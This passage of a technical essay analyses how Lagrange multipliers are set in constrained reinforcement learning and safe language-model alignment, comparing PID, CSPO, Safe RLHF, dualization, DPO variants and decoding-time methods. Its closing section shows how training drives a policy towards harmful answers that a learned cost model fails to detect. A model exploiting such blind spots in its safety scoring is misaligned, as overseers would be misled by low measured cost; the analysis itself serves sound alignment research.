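ADRC is closer to PID than Zhang and colleagues suggest when they present PID as a special case of it. When they substitute their disturbance estimate into the formula for λ, they get a proportional, an integral and a derivative term, plus a small correction for the moving target. ADRC mainly adds the moving target and a new way of choosing the gains. In their test on RacecarGoal, removing the moving target raised the violation rate from 33% to 65%. The gains still matter too, since changing one from 0.01 to 1 raised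 the rate from 20% to 70%.

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, kept the standard update for λ and added a temporary penalty whenever the policy exceeds its limit. The effective multiplier is

λ + α[g]₊ / (‖∇g‖² + ε),

where [g]₊ is the current violation, ε is a small number that prevents division by zero, and α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the violation to correct in one step. This is proportional control with an automatic gain. ‖∇g‖ measures how sharply the cost responds to a change in the policy's parameters. With a violation of 10 and α = 1, the extra penalty is 2.5 if the gradient's size is 2, but only 0.1 if it is 10. A policy on a gentle slope has to move further to get back to the limit, while on a steep slope the same penalty would send it far past.

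The extra penalty disappears once the policy is within the cost limit, so it doesn't change which policies solve the original problem. Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with eleven other methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The table gives the final return on four of the tasks, with the cost in brackets. The cost limit was 25.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PID | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) | 23.8 (23.7) |
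| CarGoal | 27.7 (26.8) | 6.2 (24.6) | 27.1 (24.0) |
| Ant speed limit | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,190 (25.3) | 3,232 (24.5) |
| HalfCheetah speed limit | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,798 (24.2) | 2,008 (15.5) |

Among the methods that stayed within the limit, CSPO had the highest return on all four navigation tasks. PID again did well on speed limits and poorly on navigation, where its return on PointGoal and CarGoal was less than a third of PPO-Lagrangian's. Stooke and colleagues got good navigation results in 2020 with hand-tuned gains, so the later failures may come from the choice of gains. Such sensitivity to the gains would still be a serious drawback for language models, because each training run is expensive and there may be few chances to tune.

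CSPO also needs some tuning. Belouadah and colleagues used α = 0.85 for the speed-limit tasks and 0.3 for navigation. They warn that the method depends on accurate estimates of the cost gradient, which can be noisy when costs are rare.

### The update in Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues kept the division by 1 + λ but changed how λ moves. In their update,

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(J_C − d).

Updating ln λ keeps λ positive without clipping. The extra λ on the right comes from the chain rule, because the derivative of λ(J_C − d) with respect to ln λ is λ(J_C − d). This change strongly affects how the multiplier behaves.

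With α = 0.04, the value in the second and third rounds, and an average cost 2 above the limit, one update raises λ from 1 to about 1.083, but if λ has decayed to 0.05, one update raises it only to 0.0502. If the average cost stays 2 above the limit, it takes about 240 updates for λ to get from 0.05 back to 1. The standard rule with the same step size would take 12. Even an update that multiplied λ by the same factor each time, without the extra λ, would take fewer than 40.

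The multiplier can be slow to rise after a long safe period. At λ = 0.05, the cost has less than 5% of the weight in the policy's objective. If the model then finds a way to earn reward through harmful answers, the penalty will hardly increase at first.

At the other extreme, λ can grow explosively. If λ starts at 1 and the excess stays at 2, λ reaches about 4 after 10 updates, 16 after 13, and more than 8,000 after 15. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the policy's steps from growing with λ, but the policy then learns almost entirely from the cost. λ can also fall just as abruptly. At λ = 500, a single update with the average cost 1 below the limit would reduce λ to about 0.000001, and recovering would take millions of updates.

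In a real run the cost should fall as λ rises, so these extremes may never occur. A ceiling on λ, like the one in Safe RLHF-V, would rule them out. Dai and colleagues' list of settings doesn't include a ceiling or a delay before λ starts moving, though the released code could contain either.

| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Step size α for ln λ | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
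| KL coefficient β | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weight on instruction examples | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Passes through the prompts | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Policy learning rate | Falls over the round | Constant | Constant |

The weight on instruction examples applies to another term in the objective, which keeps training the model to reproduce the answers in Alpaca's instruction data. Like the KL penalty, this term restrains the policy, and its weight doesn't depend on λ. The weight was eight times larger in the first round than in the third, so the rounds differed in how freely the policy could respond to λ as well as in how fast λ moved. The policy's learning rate also fell towards the end of the first round. If α stayed fixed, λ became faster relative to the policy, the opposite of what many convergence proofs require.

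Dai and colleagues estimate J_C with a moving average of the cost model's scores. This reduces noise, but the average partly reflects the policy's behavior from several batches ago, so it adds delay to a signal that already lags. Stooke and colleagues smooth only their proportional and derivative terms.

### How many times λ moves

A multiplier that takes 240 updates to recover matters much more in a short run than in a long one. Stooke and colleagues trained for 40 million steps and updated λ once every 13,312 steps, or about 3,000 times.

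Language-model runs can be much shorter. The number of updates depends on the number of prompts, the batch size, and the number of passes through the prompts. One pass through 27,000 prompts in batches of 128 would give about 210 updates, and three passes about 630. Safe RLHF used batches of 16 prompts per processor, so its total number of updates also depends on the number of processors.

Oscillation is harder to see in a training run with few updates. If one full oscillation takes 300 updates, a robot training run of 3,000 updates contains ten, and its plot shows a wave. With the same dynamics, a language-model run of 210 updates would end before completing one. Its plot might show only a cost that falls and then starts to rise again, and whether the final model met the cost limit would depend on where in the oscillation training stopped.

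### The last model and the average model

Many guarantees for primal–dual training apply to the average over a run. Developers normally release the last iterate, which can differ greatly from that average even in simple constrained problems.

The opening example of a hurried and a cautious policy is such a problem. If p is the probability of choosing the hurried policy, the Lagrangian is

L = 7 − 30(p − 0.5)(λ − 0.2).

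L is linear in each of p and λ when the other is fixed. Problems with this structure are called bilinear. The solution is p = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, but when λ = 0.2, L has the same value for every p, so its gradient does not move p towards 0.5.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, use a general bilinear problem to show what goes wrong. In its simplest form, with singular value 1, there is one policy variable x and one multiplier variable y, both measured from their correct values. With a step size of 0.1, the updates are

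x ← x + 0.1y and y ← y − 0.1x.

If both updates use the old values, the new squared distance from the solution is (x + 0.1y)² + (y − 0.1x)² = 1.01(x² + y²). The distance therefore grows by about half a percent at every step (a factor of √1.01). After 1,000 steps, the variables are about 145 times as far from the solution as at the start. Probabilities can't leave the range from 0 to 1, so a real policy would end up cycling instead of moving away without limit.

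Using the new x instead of the old one in the multiplier's update helps. The variables then circle the solution at roughly the same distance forever. The last point is no closer to the solution than the first, but the average over 1,000 steps is at most about 3% of the original distance away, because points on opposite sides cancel. To use the average policy, a developer would have to save many checkpoints and choose one at random for each prompt, and some of those checkpoints would break the limit on their own.

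### What the KL penalty damps

The KL penalty makes the objective in language-model training curved rather than purely bilinear. For a given λ there is one best policy, and the penalty pulls the model back if it overshoots that policy. This acts as extra friction in the spring equation.

Subtracting (μ/2)x² from the objective in the example above, where μ is the strength of the penalty, shows a simple version of the effect. When both updates use the old values, the distance changes by a factor of about √(1 − 0.1μ + 0.01) per step. Over 1,000 steps, it still grows about twelvefold at μ = 0.05, but shrinks to less than 1% of its starting value at μ = 0.2. If the multiplier's update uses the new x, the distance shrinks to about 8% of its starting value even at μ = 0.05.

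The KL penalty can stop the cycling, but only if it is strong enough relative to the step sizes. Li and colleagues say that standard training may fail to converge in the last iterate even with the penalty, and demonstrate this in an example with one prompt and two possible responses. They used large step sizes (0.6) and a weak penalty (β = 0.05), so the example doesn't show that failure is likely at the much smaller steps people normally use.

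The penalty acts only on the policy, so it doesn't move λ towards its correct value or improve a noisy or delayed cost estimate. It also changes the solution, since a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference and gives up some reward. A proportional term avoids this drawback because it is zero when the cost is at its limit.

In Safe RLHF, the KL penalty doesn't weaken when λ is large, because half of it is added to the cost. If all of it were subtracted from the reward, dividing by 1 + λ would reduce its weight just when the multiplier was moving fastest.

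### Optimistic primal–dual training

Li and colleagues' remedy is to update the policy and the multiplier each in response to the other's predicted value instead of its previous one. Each iteration first makes a provisional update of both. It then returns to the starting point and makes the actual updates, with the policy responding to the provisional λ and the multiplier responding to the provisional policy's cost. The method is "optimistic" in the sense that it relies on this prediction.

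The standard shortcut is to replace the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. In the bilinear example, after 1,000 steps with a step size of 0.1, this leaves the variables at about 0.6% of their original distance from the solution, compared with 145 times the original distance when using the current gradient alone.

For the constrained RLHF problem, Li and colleagues prove that the last iterate converges. The sum of two errors, the KL divergence between the best policy and the current one and the squared error in λ, is at most a constant times ρ^(t−1) after t iterations, where ρ is less than 1. The theorem has three main assumptions:

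- Some policy meets every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition).
- The scores from the reward and cost models are bounded.
- The reference model gives every possible response at least some minimum probability, p_min.

Slater's condition is reasonable for an ordinary limit on the average cost, but RePO's constraint fails it, so the theorem doesn't cover that method.

The theorem also assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities and that each update finds the exact optimum, neither of which holds for a neural network. For networks, Li and colleagues prove the weaker result that the last iterate reaches a neighbourhood of the best policy the network can represent. This result assumes that some network satisfies Slater's condition, that small changes in parameters cause only small changes in log-probabilities, and that the error in each update is bounded.

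The size of the neighbourhood depends on the update errors and on p_min, and it includes a factor of up to 2/(1 − ρ). If ρ were 0.999, this factor could be as large as 2,000. For long responses, p_min is also tiny. A response of 300 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁰, and many responses are much less likely. The result is a good reason to expect optimistic updates to be more stable, but it gives little idea of how close a real language model will get.

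Li and colleagues also tested the method on Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from the first round of Safe RLHF. They chose step sizes to make standard training unstable. The policy's learning rate was about five times Safe RLHF's, and the step size for λ was 0.5 instead of 0.01 or 0.04. Optimistic training met the safety constraint with competitive rewards, while standard training ended with worse safety. On test prompts, the optimistic version scored better on both reward and cost.

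This is good evidence that optimistic updates tolerate larger steps, but it doesn't show that Safe RLHF's own settings caused oscillation or that optimism would have improved its results. The same reward and cost models guided the training and scored the test responses, so the comparison measures how well each method optimised those scores, not actual harm.

### PID control on a language model

In their experiment, Li and colleagues trained the policy with ordinary PPO and used the optimistic shortcut only for ln λ. If g_t is the gradient for λ at update t, each step adds a multiple of

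2g_t − g_(t−1) = g_t + (g_t − g_(t−1)).

Over many updates, the first part adds up to a running total, and the second part cancels except for the latest and initial gradients. The result is an integral term plus a proportional term, so the optimistic update is a form of PI control on ln λ, although Li and colleagues don't describe it that way.

None of the language-model papers cited so far tests a PID multiplier by name, so this is the closest experiment. It has no derivative term, and its proportional and integral gains are equal, whereas Stooke and colleagues got their smoothest training on robots with a proportional gain hundreds of times larger than the integral one. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a stronger proportional term would help.

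The method is not specific to robots. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) applies a related controller to constrained problems in general and treats the model's own update as a black box. The controller requires only a measurement of the violation and a model whose violation falls when λ rises. Safe RLHF already measures its average cost for every update of λ, so adding a proportional term would take very little extra computation. Choosing the gains would be the difficult part, because it has not been easy in PID control on robots and there would be only a few hundred updates to test them.

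## Adaptive multiplier, precomputed multiplier or fixed weight

With λ held fixed, constrained training is ordinary training on reward minus λ times cost. If developers knew the right λ beforehand, they could avoid the swings and delays that come from adjusting it during training. Finding that λ for a robot usually means training the robot many times, but developers can estimate it for a language model before training, because the KL penalty gives a formula for the best policy.

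### The duality gap

For any λ, let D(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy can reach. D(λ) is an upper bound on the best return that constrained training can achieve within the cost limit, because the penalty term never reduces the Lagrangian below the return for a policy that keeps to the limit. The dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest bound, and the duality gap is the difference between that bound and the best return within the limit.

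In the opening example, the hurried policy had a return of 10 and a cost of 40, the cautious one had a return of 4 and a cost of 10, and the cost limit was 25. D(λ) is the larger of 10 − 15λ and 4 + 15λ, and its minimum is 7, at λ = 0.2. Choosing between the policies with a fair coin also gives a return of 7, so the gap is zero. But suppose the robot's network can represent either policy but no mixture of them. Then only the cautious policy is within the limit, so the best permitted return drops to 4 while the bound stays at 7, leaving a gap of 3.

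Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero even when states and actions are continuous, as they are for a robot. Their theorem assumes Slater's condition and bounded rewards and costs. The proof relies on mixing policies: if one policy is best at a limit of 10 and another at 40, some policy achieves any weighted average of their returns and costs, so the best return at a limit in between is at least the corresponding weighted average of the two returns. For a language model, a policy that always refuses will usually satisfy Slater's condition, provided that refusals score below the limit.

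The theorem allows the policy to be any rule, but a network can't represent every rule. Paternain and colleagues therefore consider networks that can imitate any policy to within an error ε in each state. Over an episode, the error in how often the robot visits each state and takes each action is at most ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε with a discount factor of 0.99. They conclude that the theorem's result almost holds for a good enough network. A language model that answers once has no later states, but its errors can still build up from token to token. If each token's distribution is off by at most ε, the distribution over 300-token responses can be off by as much as 300ε.

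*ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains language models to turn questions into database queries, gives a similar bound for an adaptive multiplier, in which the gap depends mainly on how well the network can imitate an unrestricted policy. These results explain why larger networks should help, but ε is hard to measure for a real model.

Uncertainty about transition probabilities can also create a duality gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a policy must perform well under the worst of several possible sets of transition probabilities. The gap is zero when only one set is possible and positive otherwise. This shouldn't affect single-turn language models, which have no uncertain transitions. Even if developers apply the limit to the worst of several cost models, the worst average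 cost is still a convex function of the response probabilities, so strong duality still holds. The gap would return for an assistant that takes many steps on a computer.

### What the KL penalty adds

For a given λ, the policy with the best balance of reward, cost and distance from the reference model is

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((R(x, y) − λC(x, y))/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. This is the formula that Ziegler and colleagues used to check PPO, with R − λC in place of the reward.

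Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, and β = 1. A harmful answer has R = 2 and C = 1, and a refusal has R = 0 and C = −1. The average cost must be at most zero, so the model may answer at most half the time. After the penalty, the answer scores 2 − λ and the refusal scores λ, so the odds of answering are exp(2 − 2λ) to 1. With λ = 0, the model answers 88% of the time and the average cost is 0.76. With λ = 1, the odds are even and the average cost is zero, so λ* = 1.

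The table shows how often the model answers if λ is slightly wrong.

| λ | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | No KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | Almost 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 55% | 88% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 50% | Anything from 0% to 100% |
| 1.1 | 45% | 12% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 27% | Almost 0% | 0% |

Without the KL penalty, answering and refusing score equally at λ*, just as the hurried and cautious policies tied at the right λ. With the penalty, each λ has exactly one best policy, and a small error in λ changes behaviour by a limited amount that depends on β. At β = 0.1, the value in Safe RLHF, a 10% error in λ changes the share of harmful answers from 50% to either 88% or 12%.

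Substituting the best policy back into the Lagrangian gives the dual function:

D(λ) = β E_x [ln E_(y∼π_ref) exp((R − λ(C − d))/β)].

In the example this is ln(½e^(2−λ) + ½e^λ), which has a minimum of 1 at λ = 1. The even split has an average reward of 1 and no KL penalty, so it reaches the bound.

The only policy in this formula is the reference model, so researchers can sample responses from it, score them once, and search for the minimum of D without training anything. The search is easy because the slope of D is d minus the average cost of π_λ, and that average can only fall or stay the same as λ rises. If the average cost exceeds d at one λ, the right value must be larger.

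Changing a robot's policy also changes which states the robot reaches. An engineer can in principle reweight recorded episodes to account for this, but the weights become extremely uneven over 1,000 steps, and a badly trained robot has few useful episodes to reweight. Reweighting suits a language model much better, because the model starts from a capable reference policy and answers in one step.

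### Computing the multiplier before training

*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds a two-stage method on this formula. The first stage finds λ* from scored samples, and the second trains the language model once on R − λ*C. The method can reuse the same scores to try a different limit or β.

The constraint requires the trained model to be safer than the reference model by a chosen margin, instead of setting an absolute limit. If cost scores are shifted by an unknown amount for each prompt, the shift is the same for both models and cancels in the comparison. But the constraint only sets how much safer the model must become, so a large improvement on a very unsafe reference could still leave an unsafe model.

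They tested the method on Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from the first round of Safe RLHF. They drew 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, then computed a multiplier λ for each of eight safety margins and trained a model with each λ. The predicted improvements in safety closely matched the measured ones, and the trained models nearly met their constraints. In comparisons judged by GPT-4 Turbo, the method gave the best trade-off between helpfulness and safety among those tested, which included the first Safe RLHF model.

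This is good evidence that an adaptive multiplier isn't necessary. The starting model, reward model and cost model were the same as in the first round of Safe RLHF, and a constant λ did at least as well. But the training algorithm was different, so part of the advantage could have come from replacing PPO.

Estimates based on samples from the reference can be inaccurate. At β = 0.1, a response that scores one point higher gets about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times the weight, so one or two of the 128 responses can dominate the estimate for a prompt. A response that the reference produces once in 10,000 attempts will usually be missing from the sample, even if the best policy would produce it often.

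The calculation also assumes that training can reach the ideal policy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, address this by repeatedly training the model for the current λ, measuring how it does on the constraints and adjusting λ. Because each adjustment uses the trained network's behaviour, λ can correct for what the network failed to learn. They prove that the result is optimal up to a gap that depends on how closely the network can imitate an unrestricted policy. The method requires several rounds of training, which Li and colleagues point out can take a lot of computation.

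### Fitting preferences without reinforcement learning

Huang and colleagues trained their models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which replaces the reinforcement-learning loop with ordinary supervised training. DPO uses the closed-form policy in reverse. If a model is the best policy for some reward, the reward of a response must equal β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for the prompt. The constant cancels when people compare two responses to the same prompt. The probability that they prefer y₁ to y₂ is then the logistic function of

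β log [π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log [π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)],

so researchers can adjust π until it predicts people's choices, without training a reward model first.

A constraint complicates this because datasets like PKU-SafeRLHF record which response is more helpful and which is more harmful, but not which has the higher value of R − λC.

Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) generate the missing labels in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*. Their method, C-DPO, scores each response with a reward model and a cost model, draws a new preference from the combined scores, runs DPO, and adjusts λ based on the trained model's average cost. The table shows average scores for five responses to each of 2,000 prompts, with a cost limit of zero.

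| Model | Reward | Cost | Standard deviation of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B after supervised fine-tuning | 1.78 | 10.63 | 19.72 |
| Ordinary DPO | 6.16 | 12.45 | 18.63 |
| Safe RLHF, round one | 0.39 | −11.64 | 10.14 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 | 12.41 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 | 16.70 |

Liu and colleagues call λ = 0.4 the best choice because it earns more reward while staying within the limit. That is correct under the stated objective, but the average cost is so close to zero, and the costs are so widely spread, that many responses probably score as harmful. Tuning λ precisely raises the average cost to the limit. The comparison with Safe RLHF favours C-DPO because C-DPO started from Llama 2, while the Safe RLHF model started from the older Alpaca-7B.

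PD-DPO, which Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) introduce in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, needs no separate reward or cost model. It first runs DPO on the helpfulness labels to get a model π_R. It then trains π on the harm labels, setting the probability that people find y₁ more harmful than y₂ to the logistic function of

(β/λ) · [log (π_R(y₁|x)/π(y₁|x)) − log (π_R(y₂|x)/π(y₂|x))].

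Relative to the helpful model, π must therefore reduce the probability of the more harmful answer by more than that of the less harmful one, and the difference grows with λ. The multiplier still changes, but only between training runs.

SafeDPO, from Kim and colleagues, has no multiplier to choose. Du and colleagues say it swaps the labels whenever people preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, then runs DPO once. They report that PD-DPO performs much better, but PD-DPO is their own method. The table uses their count of trained models, except in the last row, where the method changes no language-model weights.

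| Method | How it sets λ | Models to train |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjusts it throughout PPO | 3 |
| C-DPO | Adjusts it between runs of DPO | 3 |
| One-shot dualisation | Computes it before training | 3 |
| Repeated dualisation | Adjusts it after each full training run | 3 |
| PD-DPO | Adjusts it between training runs | 2 |
| SafeDPO | Has none | 1 |
| LARA | Computes it before the model is used | 2 |

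### Applying the multiplier at decoding time

If the best policy is a reweighted version of the reference model, developers can also leave the model unchanged and reweight its outputs as it generates an answer. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) uses duality to do this, but its λ depends on the prompt and the text so far, and solving for it iteratively while a user waits would take too long. LARA, the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, instead computes a single λ in advance from a small set of prompts.

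In the simplest form of the method, the model writes several complete responses to a prompt, and a program returns the one with the highest R − λC. Selecting the best of several responses isn't exactly the same as sampling from the closed-form policy, so the computed λ needs testing. With Llama 3.2 3B, the method gave λ* = 0.6. Smaller values exceeded the cost limit, and larger ones met it but reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. The pattern was the same with Qwen 2.5 3B.

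The results were less clear when GPT-4o mini rated the responses. Its scores hardly changed between λ = 0, λ = 0.6 and λ = 2. The paper attributes this to GPT-4o mini's tendency to rate helpfulness and harmlessness as if they were a single quality. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate reward and cost models that served as evaluators. That may be right, but it is also possible that changing λ mostly changed features that affect the cost models' scores and matter little for real harm. Human ratings could help distinguish between these explanations.

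Safe RLHF had the best overall trade-off under both kinds of evaluation, which suggests that training the model is still worth the expense. LARA's main advantage is that a developer who changes the safety limit only has to search for a new λ. However, every answer requires generating and scoring several candidates.

LARA also applies λ to partial responses as the model writes each token. The theory doesn't guarantee that this keeps responses within the cost limit, because the right probability for the next token depends on every way the response could continue. The reward model scored all the token-by-token versions as less helpful than the model they started from.

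### Penalties that only need to be large enough

An exact penalty removes the need to know λ* precisely. Instead of charging for all cost, it charges only for the excess over the limit:

maximise J_R(π) − κ max(0, J_C(π) − d).

If strong duality holds and κ is greater than λ*, the best policy for this objective is also the best policy within the limit. In the two-response example, λ* is 1. With κ = 3 and the same KL penalty, the model still answers half the time, because the penalty is zero up to that rate and beyond it outweighs the gain from answering more often. An ordinary fixed weight of 3 penalizes cost even when the average is well within the limit, so the model would answer less than 2% of the time.

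Penalized proximal policy optimization (P3O), a 2022 algorithm for simulated robots, combines this penalty with PPO's clipped objective. Developers only need to guess an upper bound for λ*, and have no second variable to update. But the penalty switches on abruptly at the limit, so a batch that happens to look slightly unsafe triggers the full weight κ, and the next batch may trigger no penalty. A very large κ is therefore safe in theory but can make training jerky.

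An exact penalty on the average cost should suit language models, because that average is easy to estimate from a batch of responses. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* already uses a fixed penalty on text. However, penalizing the average still lets very safe responses offset harmful ones, unless each response's cost is clipped so that it can't fall below zero, as in RePO.

### Fixed and moving multipliers on robots

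The most thorough comparison comes from Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They did 2,480 training runs of 35 million steps each across eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. On every task, they trained robots with 25 fixed values of λ from 0.1 to 10, using ten random seeds for each value. They used the results to estimate the best fixed λ at two cost limits per task, then compared it with the standard adaptive multiplier and a PID-controlled one.

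That gives 16 combinations of task and limit. The table shows how often each method kept its average cost within the limit, and how often it had the highest return among the methods that did.

| Method | Within the limit | Highest return within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed λ | 9 of 16 | 2 |
| Standard moving multiplier | 12 of 16 | 7 |
| PID multiplier | 9 of 16 | 6 |

No method met the limit in the remaining case. The best method for a task often changed with the limit. Of the four navigation tasks, the standard multiplier won three at a limit of 10, and PID won three at a limit of 25. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no update rule is always best and recommend testing every method at several limits. They tried only one setting of the PID gains, so the comparison is weak evidence of what careful tuning could achieve.

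A fixed λ chosen from 250 runs per task did worst, even though in theory it should match the others. One reason is that the same λ can produce policies with very different costs depending on the seed. On the four speed-limit tasks with a limit of 400, the standard deviation of the cost across seeds was between 199 and 428 with a fixed λ, between 35 and 191 with the standard multiplier, and between 25 and 132 with PID. Unlike a fixed λ, an adaptive multiplier raises the penalty if a run learns a riskier policy.

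A moving multiplier therefore corrects for differences between training runs, a practical benefit that duality theory leaves out. This benefit was much less clear on the navigation tasks, where the spread under a fixed λ was sometimes smaller. It may also matter less for language models, since every run starts from the same capable reference model and the KL penalty keeps it close to that model. Nobody has run a comparison of this size on language models.

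The experiments also show why one weight won't suit every limit. λ* is the slope of the best return against the permitted cost at the chosen limit, and this slope is steep in some ranges and nearly flat in others. With the Point robot on the Circle task, tightening a limit below about 20 reduces the return a great deal, while tightening it from 150 to 100 reduces it very little.

### Was the Safe RLHF comparison fair?

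Dai and colleagues trained models on R − νC with ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and asked GPT-4 to compare their answers with Alpaca-7B's. The two smallest weights favoured helpfulness over safety, and the three largest did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but the adaptive multiplier still outperformed both.

By the duality argument, some fixed weight should have come close to the same result. The tested weights may have missed it, since none were between 0.01 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1. Liu and colleagues settled on 0.4 and LARA on 0.6, but those values come from different reward and cost models and may not apply here.

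The two methods may also have had KL penalties of different strengths. Because Safe RLHF divides by 1 + λ, it is equivalent to training on R − λC with a KL weight of (β/2)(1 + λ). With β = 0.1, that weight is 0.1 when λ = 1, but 0.055 when λ = 0.1 and 0.55 when λ = 10. If the fixed-weight runs used R − νC with the usual β, the two methods had the same KL weight only when λ was 1. Once Safe RLHF's model became safe and λ fell, the weaker penalty let the model move further from Alpaca-7B, which could have helped improve both scores.

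How the multiplier changes during training could also matter. A multiplier that starts high and then falls teaches the model to avoid harm first and leaves more of the later training for helpfulness. A fixed weight can't do this, and the two methods may produce different models even if they have the same ideal solution. This would be an advantage of changing λ, but the experiment can't separate it from the effects of the wide spacing of the fixed weights or the changing KL penalty.

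The result shows that adapting the multiplier during training can save a developer from choosing a bad weight, since five of the seven fixed weights clearly favoured one goal over the other. It is weaker evidence that the multiplier must change during training. A better test would train with a fixed multiplier from the start, either the final λ from a Safe RLHF run or λ* computed as Huang and colleagues did, with the same KL penalty and several random seeds.

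### What developers have disclosed

Dai and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 2 (2023) as an example of setting the balance between helpfulness and safety by hand. Llama 2's rule was closer to a switch than a weighted sum. Meta trained separate helpfulness and safety reward models. During PPO, it scored a response only on safety if the prompt had a safety tag or the response's safety score was below 0.15, so extra helpfulness couldn't make up for a safety score below that threshold. It scored all other responses only on helpfulness.

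In 2024, Meta researchers published constrained generative policy optimization (CGPO), which has several judges check each response. Some are simple programs and others are language models. Training favours responses that pass the checks and earn a high reward, and discourages those that fail. The method has no Lagrange multiplier to tune.

In 2025, OpenAI described another rule, used in the "safe-completion" training behind GPT-5. The reward for a response is its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score, so a completely unsafe response gets zero reward however helpful it is. The stated aim is to be as helpful as possible within the safety policy, which is very close to the aim of constrained reinforcement learning.

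These accounts cover only part of how each company trains its models, so we can't rule out an adaptive multiplier elsewhere. A multiplier has to adapt when nobody knows in advance which penalty will bring an average down to its limit. But all three rules reject or discount each unsafe response individually, so they have no average to control.

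## Optimising against a learned cost model

Every method of setting λ relies on the cost model's scores, and training adapts the policy to those scores. Training therefore favours responses whose harm the cost model underestimates. This is the main way the analogy with control fails.

### The error in the average

Let C*(x, y) be the true harm of a response, on the same scale as the cost model's score C(x, y), and let e = C* − C be the amount by which the model underestimates it. Averaged over the responses that a policy π produces,

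E_π[C*] = E_π[C] + E_π[e].

True cost is measured cost plus average error. Primal–dual training controls the measured cost, and the algorithm has no information about the error.

Testing a cost model on held-out responses measures its average error on those responses, most of which came from the reference model or an earlier policy. The error in the formula is instead averaged over the current policy's responses, so it can grow during training even if the cost model stays the same.

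The closed-form policy shows when it grows. If training always reaches the best policy for the current λ, a small increase in λ changes the average of any quantity f at the rate −Cov(f, C)/β, where the covariance is over responses to the same prompt. Setting f = e and C = C* − e gives

rate of change of the average error = (Var(e) − Cov(e, C*))/β.

If the errors are unrelated to true cost, the covariance is zero and the average error rises at the rate Var(e)/β. True cost falls at the rate Var(C*)/β, so the constraint still helps, but by less than the measured cost indicates. If the errors and true cost have equal variance, only half of the measured improvement is real. True cost can rise if the cost model tends to give lower scores to more harmful responses.

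A detailed answer to a dangerous question often scores well on helpfulness, so the reward encourages the policy to give such answers. The penalty discourages only the ones that the cost model detects, so training still favours the ones that the cost model misses.

### Three possible responses

Suppose β = 1 and a harmful request has three possible responses.

| Response | Reward | True cost | Measured cost | Share under the reference |
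|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | −2 | −2 | 50% |
| Detected harm | 3 | 3 | 3 | 49% |
| Missed harm | 3 | 3 | −2 | 1% |

This cost model classifies 99% of the reference model's responses correctly, compared with 86% in the last round of Safe RLHF. The next table shows the best policy at four values of λ.

| λ | Refusal | Detected harm | Missed harm | Measured cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
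| 0 | 5% | 93% | 2% | 2.67 | 2.76 |
| 0.61 | 43% | 40% | 17% | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 65% | 9% | 26% | −1.57 | −0.26 |
| 3 | 71% | 0% | 29% | −2.00 | −0.57 |

Raising λ from 0 to 3 cuts total harm from about 95% to 29%, but harm that the cost model misses rises from 2% to 29%, and raising λ further doesn't lower it. A refusal and a missed harm have the same measured cost, so the penalty doesn't change the odds between them, which are 0.50 to 0.01e³, or about 5 to 2, at every λ.

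The cost model's average error is 0.05 on the reference model's responses and 1.43 at λ = 3. At that setting, the measured cost is −2, the same as a model that always refuses would score.

The reward causes most of this growth. If missed harm earned no more reward than a refusal, its share would never exceed 2%.

### A controller with a biased sensor

The multiplier acts as an integral controller, which removes any lasting difference between the measured cost and its limit but can't correct an error in the measurement. Similarly, a thermostat set to 20 degrees will heat a room to 23 if its thermometer reads three degrees too low, and a better controller will only reach 23 faster and with less overshoot. In the example, with a limit of zero, a perfectly tuned multiplier settles at 0.61, where the measured cost is zero but the true cost is 0.86.

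The cost model's bias depends on the policy, which depends on the limit, so an engineer can't correct it by measuring it once and adjusting the limit, as they could with a constant bias. Lowering the limit from 0 to −1.9 reduces the true cost from 0.86 to −0.50, but the gap between the true cost and the limit grows from 0.86 to 1.40. No limit brings the true cost below −0.57.

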